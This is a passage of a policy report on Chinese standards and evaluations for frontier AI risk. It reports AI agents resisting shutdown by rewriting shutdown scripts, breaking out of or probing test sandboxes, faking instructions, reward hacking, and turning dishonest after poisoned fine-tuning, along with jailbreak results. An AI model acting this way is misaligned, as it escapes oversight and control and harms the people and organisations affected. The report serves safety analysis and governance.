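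## Is there a Chinese standard for frontier model risks?

No Chinese standards body had published a standard for frontier model risks by early December 2026, and none of the publicly known project titles mentions them. The agent and robot standards cover products, but some of the most serious risks in TC260's frameworks arise in a model before any product exists. The closest Chinese text is a voluntary framework from Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and Concordia AI. It sets red lines for severe risks, and crossing one can lead to limits on a model's development or release.

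### What such a standard would contain

A frontier risk standard would need a list of severe risks, tests for the abilities that create those risks, thresholds for the test results, and measures that a developer must take once a model crosses a threshold. Since 2023, several companies outside China have written such policies for themselves. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that most of these policies focus on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, advanced cyber abilities and advanced autonomous behaviour. METR, an American research group that tests AI models, lists twelve developers with such a policy in its undated *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The list includes Naver of South Korea and G42 of the United Arab Emirates, but no Chinese company.

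Suppose the named risk is an AI-assisted attack on a city's water supply. A tester could have the model attack a copy of a water company's network 50 times. The threshold might be ten successes, and the measure might be keeping the model in-house until better safeguards bring the number down. Without a threshold and a measure, a developer could report 18 successes and still release the model.

The threshold also needs a margin, because models improve between tests. If the number of successes rises by two a month and the developer tests every three months, a model can gain six between tests. With an early warning at four successes, a model that scored three could reach nine by the next test, which is still under the limit. With a warning at eight, a model that scored seven could reach 13. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that companies' policies differ on how often to test,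 how much margin to leave and what to do if a model exceeds a limit. Some would delete the model's weights, while others would only pause development. A standard would have to settle these questions or tell developers how to settle them.

### National standards and projects

WG9 would be the natural group to write such a standard, but none of the ten WG9 projects on SESEC's agenda for spring 2026 mentions weapons, self-replication or loss of control in its title. The planned standard on code generation could include tests of whether a model writes attack programs, and the one on grading AI applications could put the most dangerous uses in a separate class, but neither would amount to a frontier risk standard. One of the 16 proposals WG9 discussed in May could cover the subject under a general title.

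WG9's chair, Zhou Bowen, also directs the Shanghai laboratory that helped write the voluntary framework. In *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?*, a ChinaTalk podcast transcript from May 2026, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment describes the laboratory as one of the organisations in China most concerned about AI safety. If the framework becomes a national standard, WG9 is the most likely route. Zhou would still need member companies to support the project and the Standardization Administration to approve it.

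The closest finished national standard is GB/T 46347-2025, for assessing how well an organisation manages AI risks. An assessor looks at six domains: planning, communication, risk assessment, risk treatment, monitoring, and review. A quantitative score then places the organisation on a scale from "initial" to "optimization", according to SESEC's *SAC/SC42 (Artificial Intelligence) April Updates* (2026). SESEC doesn't give the weights or the score needed for each level.

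The six domains would suit frontier risks quite well. In the water company example, a developer would decide who is responsible (planning), tell the utilities what the model can do (communication), run the simulated attacks (assessment), restrict the model (treatment), watch for misuse (monitoring) and revise its procedures afterwards (review). This flexibility comes from the standard's sources, which include China's adoption of ISO 31000, an international standard for any kind of risk.

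But the domains help only with the risks an organisation lists. Dangerous capabilities are not among the core sources of risk in GB/T 46347, which are algorithmic discrimination, biased data, invasion of privacy, misuse of deepfakes and "information cocoons", in which people see only what they already like.

GB/T 46347 is voluntary. CESI has announced pilot assessments in the software, internet, finance and defence industries, and SESEC expects state-linked and large private customers to start asking suppliers for a rating. That could make the standard compulsory in practice for some companies. It still couldn't stop the release of a particular model, because the rating applies to the organisation.

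### The incident response guide

TC260 released a practice guide on responding to AI security incidents on 22 September 2025, a week after Framework 2.0 warned of AI vying with humanity for control. The guide covers harmful or illegal content, data security and cyberattacks. It contains nothing on loss of control, according to AI Safety in China, a newsletter from Concordia AI. The guide's closest example to a frontier risk is probably an AI system that shares hacking techniques, which it classes as harmful content.

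A company grades an incident on four levels, based on the importance of the services or data affected, the business loss and the harm to society. The most serious level includes large-scale AI misinformation that threatens national security, and the level below it includes a mass leak of sensitive personal data. The company prepares by setting up a response team and running drills. It monitors the model's inputs, outputs, parameters and traffic, and contains an incident by suspending the service or retraining the model. It reports significant incidents to regulators and reviews them afterwards.

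The guide doesn't fit well when a model under test gets onto the internet and breaks into another company's servers. Its examples of cyberattacks are tampering with a model and flooding a service with traffic, where the AI system is the victim rather than the attacker. A developer that counts only its own losses could also grade the break-in at the lowest level, because its own service is running normally and it has lost no money. One sentence telling developers to count harm to outsiders would fix much of this.

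Like all practice guides, this one is not binding. It mostly applies once a service is running, so it cannot hold back a release. Concordia AI argues that the response teams and reporting channels could still be used for frontier risks later. That seems right, because a developer that already knows whom to call at the CAC will report a break-out faster.

### The industry commitments

AIIA, the alliance of Chinese AI companies and institutes, published a set of voluntary safety commitments in December 2024. CAICT, which runs the alliance's secretariat, led a revision and released it with Tsinghua University, the Shanghai laboratory and others at the World AI Conference on 26 July 2025. The main additions are international cooperation and the prevention of risks in "frontier fields". IT之家 printed the full text of the revision in Chinese and English.

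Three of the seven commitments bear on frontier models. Companies promise to set "realistic" baselines for risk, to take suitable precautions when they publish a model openly, and to manage risks throughout development and use. They promise to have specialists attack a model in tests before they release or update it. They also promise to study how people could abuse AI in frontier fields and to prevent abuse in high-risk situations. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) calls this last promise "a possible nod to preventing catastrophic misuse".

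The caution is justified because the text doesn't name any weapon or dangerous ability. It also refers only to abuse (滥用) by people, so although the revision added frontier risks, it isn't clear that these include loss of control.

Each company chooses its own risk baseline, which could work as a threshold, but the text doesn't specify what happens when a model falls short of it. A company could test a model, discover that it gives good instructions for making a nerve agent, and release it anyway. That would meet its commitment to test the model, but probably not its commitment to prevent abuse. The commitments are self-discipline, and the only enforcement mentioned is that CAICT will follow up with signatories through disclosure and testing. That could matter if CAICT named the companies that failed.

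### The Shanghai framework, step by step

The framework from the Shanghai laboratory and Concordia AI is the only document here with all four parts of a frontier risk standard. Its central idea appeared in *Towards AI-45° Law* (2024), which argues for early-warning thresholds called yellow lines. A model below them would need only basic testing, while one above them would need stricter checks before it came near a red line, where the risk is extreme. The two organisations published version 1.0 in July 2025 and have since published Framework 2.0, which is separate from TC260's document of the same name.

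The risk areas have changed between editions. The laboratory's first application of the framework, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), tested models in seven areas, including cyber offence, uncontrolled AI research, self-replication, and strategic deception. An update, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), revised the tests in five areas and added harder scenarios for autonomous cyberattacks. Version 2.0 of the framework has red lines for cyber offence, biological risks, chemical risks, large-scale persuasion and manipulation, and loss of control.

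Version 2.0 largely assumes that developers keep their models on their own servers, but many Chinese developers publish their weights. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev et al., 2026) therefore adapts Version 2.0's six stages to open models. Concordia AI wrote this companion with Z.AI, the Chinese model developer formerly called Zhipu. To see how the stages work, suppose a developer has trained a model that is very good at finding software flaws and wants to publish it.

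**Identification.** The developer works out who could cause harm with the model, and how. Criminals might use it to attack hospitals. A well-meaning company might also accidentally weaken the model's safeguards by training it further on harmless data.

**Thresholds.** A red line is an outcome that nobody should accept, and a yellow line is an early sign of it. For biology, one red line in version 1.0 was "lowering barriers to acquiring and proliferating harmful biological agents". The developer places a model relative to these lines by considering together where people will run it, who might misuse it, what it can do, and how well society could withstand the harm. The same ability counts as more dangerous in an open model because the developer can't control where it runs or who uses it.

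**Analysis.** The developer estimates the risks before training the model, then tests it before and after release. An open model also needs testing with its safeguards removed. Suppose it completes 10% of the attack tasks as released but 60% after a skilled team strips the safeguards. Tse and colleagues would have the developer judge the release on the 60% figure, because a single team can strip the safeguards and share the modified model with everyone else.

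**Evaluation.** The developer places the model in one of three zones, which determine what it may do next.

| Zone | Any frontier model | A model with open weights |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Deploy with standard measures | Publish the weights, with documentation and monitoring through feedback |
| Yellow | Add safeguards and require authorisation | Release in stages, or only to approved users |
| Red | Extraordinary measures, such as limits on development and deployment | Suspend or postpone the release until re-evaluation |

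**Mitigation.** In the yellow zone, version 2.0 relies on checking users' identities, filtering the model's inputs and outputs, and overseeing its use. None of these measures works on a downloaded copy. Tse and colleagues think the best substitute is to keep hazardous material out of the training data, as TC260's Framework 2.0 also recommends, since nobody can reactivate knowledge that a model never learned. Removing knowledge after training has been less effective. Researchers have undone some of the best removal methods by training the model on as few as ten unrelated examples.

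**Governance** means that the developer's managers supervise the process and outsiders can examine it. For an open model, governance also has to cover the modified versions that other people make.

In the one real case of a developer holding back, Z.AI published the weights of its GLM-5.3 model only after finishing its safety evaluations. It first let selected security partners test the model under controlled conditions, then widened access. Although Z.AI helped write this account and did eventually release the model, the case shows that a Chinese company can delay an open release over dangerous abilities and stay in business.

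### Could the framework become a standard?

Parts of it could be used in a Chinese standard for frontier model risks. Its zones are clear, and its rule on testing an open model without its safeguards would improve almost any text TC260 has drafted.

The thresholds are harder to standardise because an inspector needs a number or at least a list. Tse and colleagues want a "holistic judgment" of the four factors instead of a test for each. A model crosses a threshold when the danger from its abilities, its users and its surroundings exceeds what society can absorb. This is a sensible way to think about risk, but two honest assessors could put the same model in different zones, and a company could argue that hospitals have become better at resisting attacks since last year.

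A related problem is that a test may not measure what its red line describes. For the biological red line, version 1.0 prescribed question sets such as WMDP-Bio and LAB-Bench. These measure knowledge and research skills, but the red line concerns whether people could more easily obtain a dangerous pathogen. A model might score well and still be of little use to someone with no laboratory experience. A standard would have to state what score counts as making a pathogen easier to obtain, and why.

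Tse and colleagues also compare each release with what people can already obtain. If existing models complete 40% of the steps in an attack and a new one completes 44%, the new one adds only four points of risk. This comparison is fair to the developer, but ten releases of this size would add 40 points without any of them looking serious. Tse and colleagues therefore advise periodic reviews of the total. A standard could go further and keep the same baseline for a few years at a time.

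The open-weight companion adopts the red lines for loss of control but leaves loss of control out of its own risk analysis, on the grounds that there is no substantial evidence that publishing weights increases the danger. An open model may be no more likely to disobey, but if it does, the developer can't switch off the copies, which seems a good reason to include the risk.

### What could hold back a release?

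The documents compare as follows.

| Document | Severe risks it names | Does it bind anyone? | Could it hold back a release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| WG9's known projects | None in the titles | Only the mandatory ones will, once finished | Not over frontier risks, judging by the titles |
| GB/T 46347-2025 | None among its core sources | No | No, because it rates organisations |
| Incident response guide | Hacking techniques, briefly | No | No, though a company may suspend a service |
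| Industry commitments, 2025 | Abuse in "frontier fields" | Signatories, by promise only | It has no rule on this |
| Shanghai framework | Cyber, biological and chemical risks, manipulation, loss of control | No | Yes, if the developer chooses to follow it |

The law doesn't currently fill the gap. Chinese legal and industry experts, including Alibaba and DeepSeek staff, explained in *Science* that China's rules focus on companies that provide AI services and exempt research and the open publication of models. According to AI Safety in China, they suggested "a more cautious approach" to frontier models because of the extreme risks from misuse. Legislators added an article on AI to the Cybersecurity Law in October 2025. The article provides for better risk monitoring and evaluation but creates no new duties for developers.

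INCITS, an American standards developer for information technology, is drafting a Framework for Managing Unique Risks from Frontier AI, which covers the whole process of risk management and mentions advanced cyber and biological threats. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI companies, supports the work. The project is still at an early stage, and ANSI's *Help Shape Standards for Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) was still inviting participants in June. China therefore has the more developed public text, although the American project is a formal standards effort, and neither yet sets a threshold that a regulator could enforce.

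### How urgent is it?

CAICT, the research institute under MIIT, gave the clearest argument against hurrying in a report of 24 November 2025. It ranked risks by the severity of the harm, its likelihood and the maturity of the technology. It rated loss of control over artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people at most intellectual work) "medium-low priority", judging the harm very severe but unlikely in the near term and the technology immature. It ranked data leaks from chatbots higher, at medium, because they already happen, though they are less severe. AI Safety in China reports that CAICT still wanted long-term monitoring and technical preparation for loss of control.

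The ranking suits an inspector with a fixed budget this year better than it suits a standards body, because standards take a long time to write. If TC260 waits until the danger is likely, it will still be drafting the standard when the danger arrives.

CAICT also grouped loss of control with self-awareness and general intelligence, but the incidents of 2026 required neither. In her warning of 1 September 2026, Wang Lihong of the CAC named five security challenges from AI. She said that leaps in models' abilities were overturning the traditional approach to security and that "extreme loss-of-control risk" was emerging (极端失控风险显现), according to 钛媒体's *中央网信办：当前人工智能领域主要面临5方面安全风险挑战* (2026). She cited recent break-outs from test environments at several technology companies, as reported in Global Times' *Top cyber regulator warns AI risks including algorithms opacity, OpenClaw-like agent hijack*.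 By CAICT's own criteria, such break-outs can no longer count as unlikely, because they have happened several times in a few months.

Wang's warning doesn't show whether China has a standard for frontier model risks. She listed loss of control alongside job losses, biased training data and "technological hegemony" by other countries, and neither report mentions her proposing a threshold or a limit on releases.

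Some experts doubt how much the break-outs prove. Xinhua's *Why U.S. AI models keep "breaking out"* (2026) quotes Andrew Soltan, an Oxford researcher, as saying that the escape happened only because the testers had deliberately turned off the safeguards. Konstantinos Gkoutzis of Imperial College London told the agency that the warning about the model's abilities "conveniently serves as an ad for it". There may be a commercial motive, but Hugging Face, the victim, also described the intrusion and had no product to advertise. Soltan's point is a good defence of closed models, but it is less reassuring in China, where leading developers publish their weights and anyone who downloads a model can turn the safeguards off.

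Suspicion of the United States also affects the debate. State Security Minister Chen Yixin wrote in September that American models could seriously endanger China's critical infrastructure, according to The Straits Times. That is a reason to improve China's defences, but limiting Chinese releases would not reduce the danger from American models. When American AI executives called for slower development, China Daily dismissed this as a "coordinated play" to preserve US dominance, according to Channel NewsAsia's version of the same article. Chinese officials can therefore take the danger seriously and still reject a pause. But the danger isn't limited to American models. Kimi K3, a Chinese model, got around a British test sandbox in August.

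Outside analysts mostly think Beijing hasn't made up its mind. Sheehan told ChinaTalk that people involved in TC260's 2025 framework had said to him that frontier safety was on the agenda, but that they didn't yet know what they thought about it. He heard conflicting accounts of how officials reacted to Mythos, an Anthropic model with strong hacking abilities. Some saw it as another cyber problem of a kind they had handled for years, while others seemed shaken.

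Sheehan suggested that China worries less than the United States about terrorists using AI because it feels less threatened by foreign non-state groups. Julian Gewirtz, a former US National Security Council official, disagreed, describing the Communist Party as obsessed with worst cases. He thinks the party is calm about chemical and biological misuse because of assumptions about what AI can do, which may already be changing. If he is right, one convincing Chinese test result could quickly start a standards project, whereas under Sheehan's explanation officials could accept the result and still see the risk as mainly other countries' problem.

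Sheehan offers a more practical explanation for the weaker frontier testing at Chinese laboratories. These laboratories already have so many legal obligations that they don't add voluntary tests, whereas American companies had few obligations and put their effort into voluntary testing. This is arguably the best argument for a Chinese standard, because companies that mostly test what the state requires would probably run frontier tests if the state required them.

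The most recent Chinese-led assessment, the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (November 2026), agrees with CAICT that crime, false information and failures of critical systems are the most pressing risks now, and that the conditions for a catastrophe are poorly understood. Unlike CAICT's ranking, it treats the need for precautions as a separate question. Where harm could be widespread and hard to reverse, it calls for tests for dangerous capabilities before deployment and thresholds set in advance. CAICT staff contributed to the report, although it doesn't represent any institution's position.

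Zhou Hui, a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, argues that a future AI law should let the State Council, China's cabinet, temporarily suspend the development or deployment of a high-risk technology, under strict criteria to prevent abuse. AI Safety in China reports that he acknowledges Chinese lawyers have no consensus on the need for such a law. If legislators adopted his proposal, a standard with published thresholds would be an obvious place to put the criteria.

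## What do tests of Chinese models show about these risks?

In tests, Chinese models already do some of the things TC260 warns about. The clearest example is in Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026). Without guardrails, the DeepSeek model avoided shutdown by rewriting shutdown scripts in 40% of the relevant cases. It showed only a limited ability to copy or improve itself in the same tests. Most of the public evidence comes from a handful of testers, and none seems to come from a test under a Chinese national standard.

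### The risk monitoring platform

Concordia AI, which co-wrote the Shanghai framework, also runs the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform. The platform's first report, on the third quarter of 2025, covered models from 15 developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. The platform tracks cyber offence, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control, according to a summary, *10 key insights from the frontier ai risk monitoring*.

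Each model gets a capability score and a safety score. The capability tests include exploiting a software flaw and finding the mistake in a laboratory procedure. The safety tests measure how often a model refuses harmful requests, how well it withstands jailbreaks (prompts meant to get around its safeguards) and how honest its answers are. The risk index appears to combine the two scores, so that a very capable model with weak safeguards gets the worst rating.

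The summary doesn't give the formula, but a made-up one shows how such an index works. Suppose the index is the capability score multiplied by the percentage by which the safety score falls short of 100. A model that scores 40 for capability and 80 for safety has an index of 40 × 20% = 8. If its successor scores 60 for capability and still 80 for safety, the index rises by half, to 12, even though the safeguards are no weaker. A rival that scores 80 for capability and 40 for safety has an index of 48, six times the first model's.

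An index like this is useful for spotting a trend and choosing which models to examine more closely. Because it isn't a probability, an index of 48 doesn't mean a model is six times as likely to cause a disaster as one with an index of 8. The index also doesn't measure how much harm would follow.

The table gives the increase in the highest index that any model had reached, over the year before the first report.

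| Area | Rise in the record index | A related test result |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | 31% | The best score for exploiting software flaws rose from 55.4 to 91.7 |
| Biological risks | 38% | Four models beat human experts at correcting laboratory procedures |
| Chemical risks | 17% | In one test, only 30% of models refused more than 80% of harmful requests |
| Loss of control | 50% | Only four models scored above 80 for honesty, and 30% scored below 50 |

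A record can only rise or stay level, so it would still go up if one developer released a carelessly made model while all the others improved. The rises therefore reflect the worst model available, which is the right thing to watch if a criminal can choose any model, but they show little about the typical one.

The loss-of-control figure warrants the most caution, because a model could answer every question truthfully and still ignore an order to stop. Concordia AI treats dishonesty as an early warning sign because a dishonest model may misrepresent its abilities or actions. That is reasonable, since people can't easily correct a system that gives them false reports.

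### The results for 2026

Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* gives two main results for 2026. The first-quarter report, announced on 29 May, found that safeguards against misuse had improved while loss-of-control safety had stagnated. An update on 12 August reported that the risk indices had risen severalfold and that multiple models had crossed a key threshold.

The split in the first quarter is plausible. A developer can reduce misuse by training a model to refuse more requests and by filtering the requests it receives, but a filter that blocks questions about nerve gas does not stop an AI agent from hiding a failed step from its user. Chinese developers also have a legal reason to work on refusals, because regulators already check their models' outputs.

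The August rise is harder to interpret because Concordia AI had launched version 2.0 of the platform on 19 July. If the new version has harder tests or a different formula, part of the rise may come from the change in measurement. The rise can be compared with the 50% rise of 2025 only if the same models have scores under both versions. Crossing the threshold had no known legal effect in China, where no public rule ties a model's release to the platform's scores.

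### Are Chinese models riskier than foreign ones?

In the 2025 report, risk seems to depend more on the developer than on the country. OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude families had consistently low risk indices in all four areas, and they were the only families that always scored above 80 against jailbreaks. Cyber, biological and chemical risks spiked early and then declined for DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen and MiniMax. Tencent's Hunyuan rose steeply in biological risks. Grok, an American family, was the one with a sharp rise in loss-of-control risk.

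Some in the Chinese industry think their models are too weak to have the problems now worrying American companies. Thorbecke reports that Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, wondered whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to encounter this "type of risk" and said developers might need to speed up to experience it.

The gap between open Chinese models and closed models is too small to be very reassuring. NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025, the estimated gap was six to ten months. If dangerous behaviour follows general ability, which is far from certain, a problem that appears in an American model in July could appear in an open Chinese model between November and February.

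### DeepSeek V4 Pro under test

DeepSeek commissioned the assessment of its own model but could not change or veto the results. Concordia AI designed the tests, ran them through the model's API and interpreted the results. It compared the model with its predecessor, with the Chinese models GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, and with OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol.

The tests covered cyber offence, biological and chemical risks, manipulation and loss of control. In all five areas, the model's dangerous abilities were below those of the best closed and open models. It could help a user find and exploit software flaws, for instance, but it couldn't carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself.

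The shutdown result is more worrying because it concerns what the model did, not only what it could do. Guardrails, which are protections the provider adds around the model, cut the rate at which it resisted shutdown from 40% to 12%. That is a large improvement, but downloaded copies don't automatically have these guardrails, and 12% is still a high failure rate for a control of last resort.

The rate in real use could be quite different from 40%, because Concordia AI found that the model often showed awareness that it was in a test, particularly on the shutdown benchmark. That awareness might make the model behave better than it would at work, or it might lead the model to treat the shutdown as part of a puzzle and resist more. The 40% figure shows that the model sometimes interferes with a shutdown, but not how often an office agent built on it would.

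Jailbreaks also lowered the model's safety scores, by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100 when attackers adapted their prompts to get around its defences. Guardrails improved its resistance by 18.2 to 47.3 points, with the biggest gain in biology. A test that uses only polite, direct questions would miss most of this, so a buyer needs to know how hard the testers tried to break the model's defences.

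### Tests by CAICT and the Shanghai laboratory

CAICT, the MIIT research institute, has focused on misuse. In November 2025 it published full results for 15 open-source coding models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.AI. Its testers had the models write code from a description, rewrite existing code, and explain code. They checked for both ordinary errors and help with attacks.

AI Safety in China lists one model's risk as "controllable", three as low, nine as medium and two as high. People without expertise got working attack code in 32.7% of attempts, and 9.5% of the outputs could do real harm without changes. When testers asked the models to rewrite code for a malicious purpose, the models resisted only 53.7% of the time.

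These findings about misuse are serious, but they don't bear on loss of control. CAICT observed that foreign evaluations tend to stress frontier risks and malicious intentions, while Chinese ones focus more on whether a model complies with domestic laws, policies and values.

For 2026, CAICT invited companies to register their models for a new round of tests in June and July, after which it would publish results and issue certificates, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. The certificates give companies a reason to take part, but a developer that expects a bad result can choose not to register, so the published results may make the industry's models look safer than they are.

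The Shanghai laboratory has tested more of the behaviour that TC260 associates with loss of control. Its 2025 tests covered self-replication, strategic deception and collusion between models, as well as misuse. All the recent frontier models fell in the green or yellow zones of the laboratory's framework, and none crossed a red line. In the 2026 update, models became dishonest on unrelated subjects after training on data that was only 1% to 5% bad. If a company adapted an open model with 10,000 examples of its own, as few as 100 bad ones could have this effect.

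The laboratory and two partner institutions also built PACEbench, a more realistic test of cyberattacks in which a model faces several computers, uncertain targets and working defences. Seven frontier models completed some simple tasks with a single weakness, but they did much worse in complex networks, and none got past a real defence such as a web application firewall. The researchers concluded in 2025 that models did not yet pose a significant threat in real attacks. The laboratory has since added 17 complex scenarios, and after the Hugging Face break-in that conclusion is no longer reliable for the best models.

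### What developers disclose about their own agents

Some of the most direct evidence comes from the developers' technical papers. Alex Colville, an analyst at the Australian think tank ASPI, surveyed them in October 2026 for reports of reward hacking, in which an agent raises its score without doing the task as intended. In 2016, for example, an OpenAI agent in a boat-racing game kept circling to hit the same targets because this earned more points than finishing the race.

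He found the problem across the Chinese papers of 2026.

| Developer | What it has reported |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Agents reached an outside site despite access restrictions, tried to fake official instructions and brought down internal systems |
| Z.AI and Xiaomi | Agents used the network access they had to look for answers outside the test |
| Moonshot | Kimi K3 sometimes crashed the company's systems during training |
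| Alibaba | Qwen3.8 tried to leave its test environment for answers |
| MiniMax | Reward hacking in mathematical proofs and chatbots, with nothing on test environments |

Most of these reports closely match the entry on unexpected behaviour in TC260's Framework 3.0. In a June paper, Alibaba's Qwen team describes reward hacking as "an inevitable consequence of sustained optimisation towards an imperfect objective". If that is right, better training will reduce the problem but not end it, and developers will also need controls outside the model. Thorbecke notes that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, co-wrote a paper that describes agents' behaviour as "untrustworthy".

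The papers don't report anything as serious as the attack on Hugging Face. Colville found no disclosure of a Chinese agent breaking out of a properly secured test environment or causing an incident in another organisation's systems, and no outside tester has produced evidence of either.

The Kimi K3 case from August is weaker evidence than the headlines suggested. The Straits Times' *China AI model evaded testing, raising security concerns* (2026) cited the US company Frontier Security as saying that the model had broken out of a British government test environment. Colville adds that the environment was misconfigured and let the model reach a list of selected websites, and that the model went straight to one of them. The model still looked for answers where it wasn't supposed to, but it used an opening that the testers had left, so the case doesn't show that it could break out of a properly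 configured environment.

In September, Alibaba's researchers also compared their model with others and found that Z.AI's GLM-5.3 was the most likely to try to leave the test environment. They didn't measure whether the attempts succeeded. Alibaba competes with Z.AI, so an independent laboratory should repeat the comparison before anyone relies on the ranking.

### Who checks the results?

China has few testers independent of both the developers and the state. Its national AI safety body, CnAISDA, is a network of existing institutions that represents China abroad and advises the government. As of June 2025, it didn't appear to have the structure to test frontier models independently (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). China has also not proposed placing independent monitors inside AI companies, a measure Anthropic has advocated, according to a Reuters report in the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard.

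Foreign governments fill a little of the gap. In July, British and American institutes published a joint assessment of one Chinese model, NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). It dealt with cyber abilities, so it doesn't show whether the model accepts correction.

Much of this evidence therefore depends on Concordia AI, whose interests could bias the results in different directions. It campaigns for stronger safety policy, so alarming results help its case, but DeepSeek paid it for the assessment. It also used a Z.AI model as a comparison in DeepSeek's test, and Z.AI staff helped write its guidance for open models, according to the list of contributors in Tse and colleagues. Concordia AI and DeepSeek agreed the fee in advance, regardless of the outcome, and the published findings include both reassuring and unflattering ones. The results look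 credible, but a second laboratory should still repeat the shutdown test.

The testers' results are also hard to combine. CAICT's "medium risk", the Shanghai laboratory's yellow zone and Concordia AI's index measure different things under different conditions. A national standard could set those conditions, including whether guardrails are on and how many attempts an attacker gets. The testers could hardly have used GB/T 45288 for this, because it has no test for dangerous abilities or resistance to shutdown.

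Outsiders also depend on what companies choose to disclose. Alibaba and DeepSeek didn't answer a 2026 safety survey by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against catastrophic AI risk, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Two non-Chinese companies, xAI and Mistral, didn't answer it either.

The rules on incidents make the problem worse, because Chinese companies must report serious cybersecurity incidents to the authorities but not to the public. Z.AI has removed its public list of software flaws that GLM-5.3 had found, and says that future findings will go through state databases. The public first heard about the Hugging Face break-in from the victim. Colville thinks the public can rely less on victims for this in China, where both the developer and the victim may tell only the government. The lack of a known Chinese break-out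 is therefore weak evidence that none has happened.
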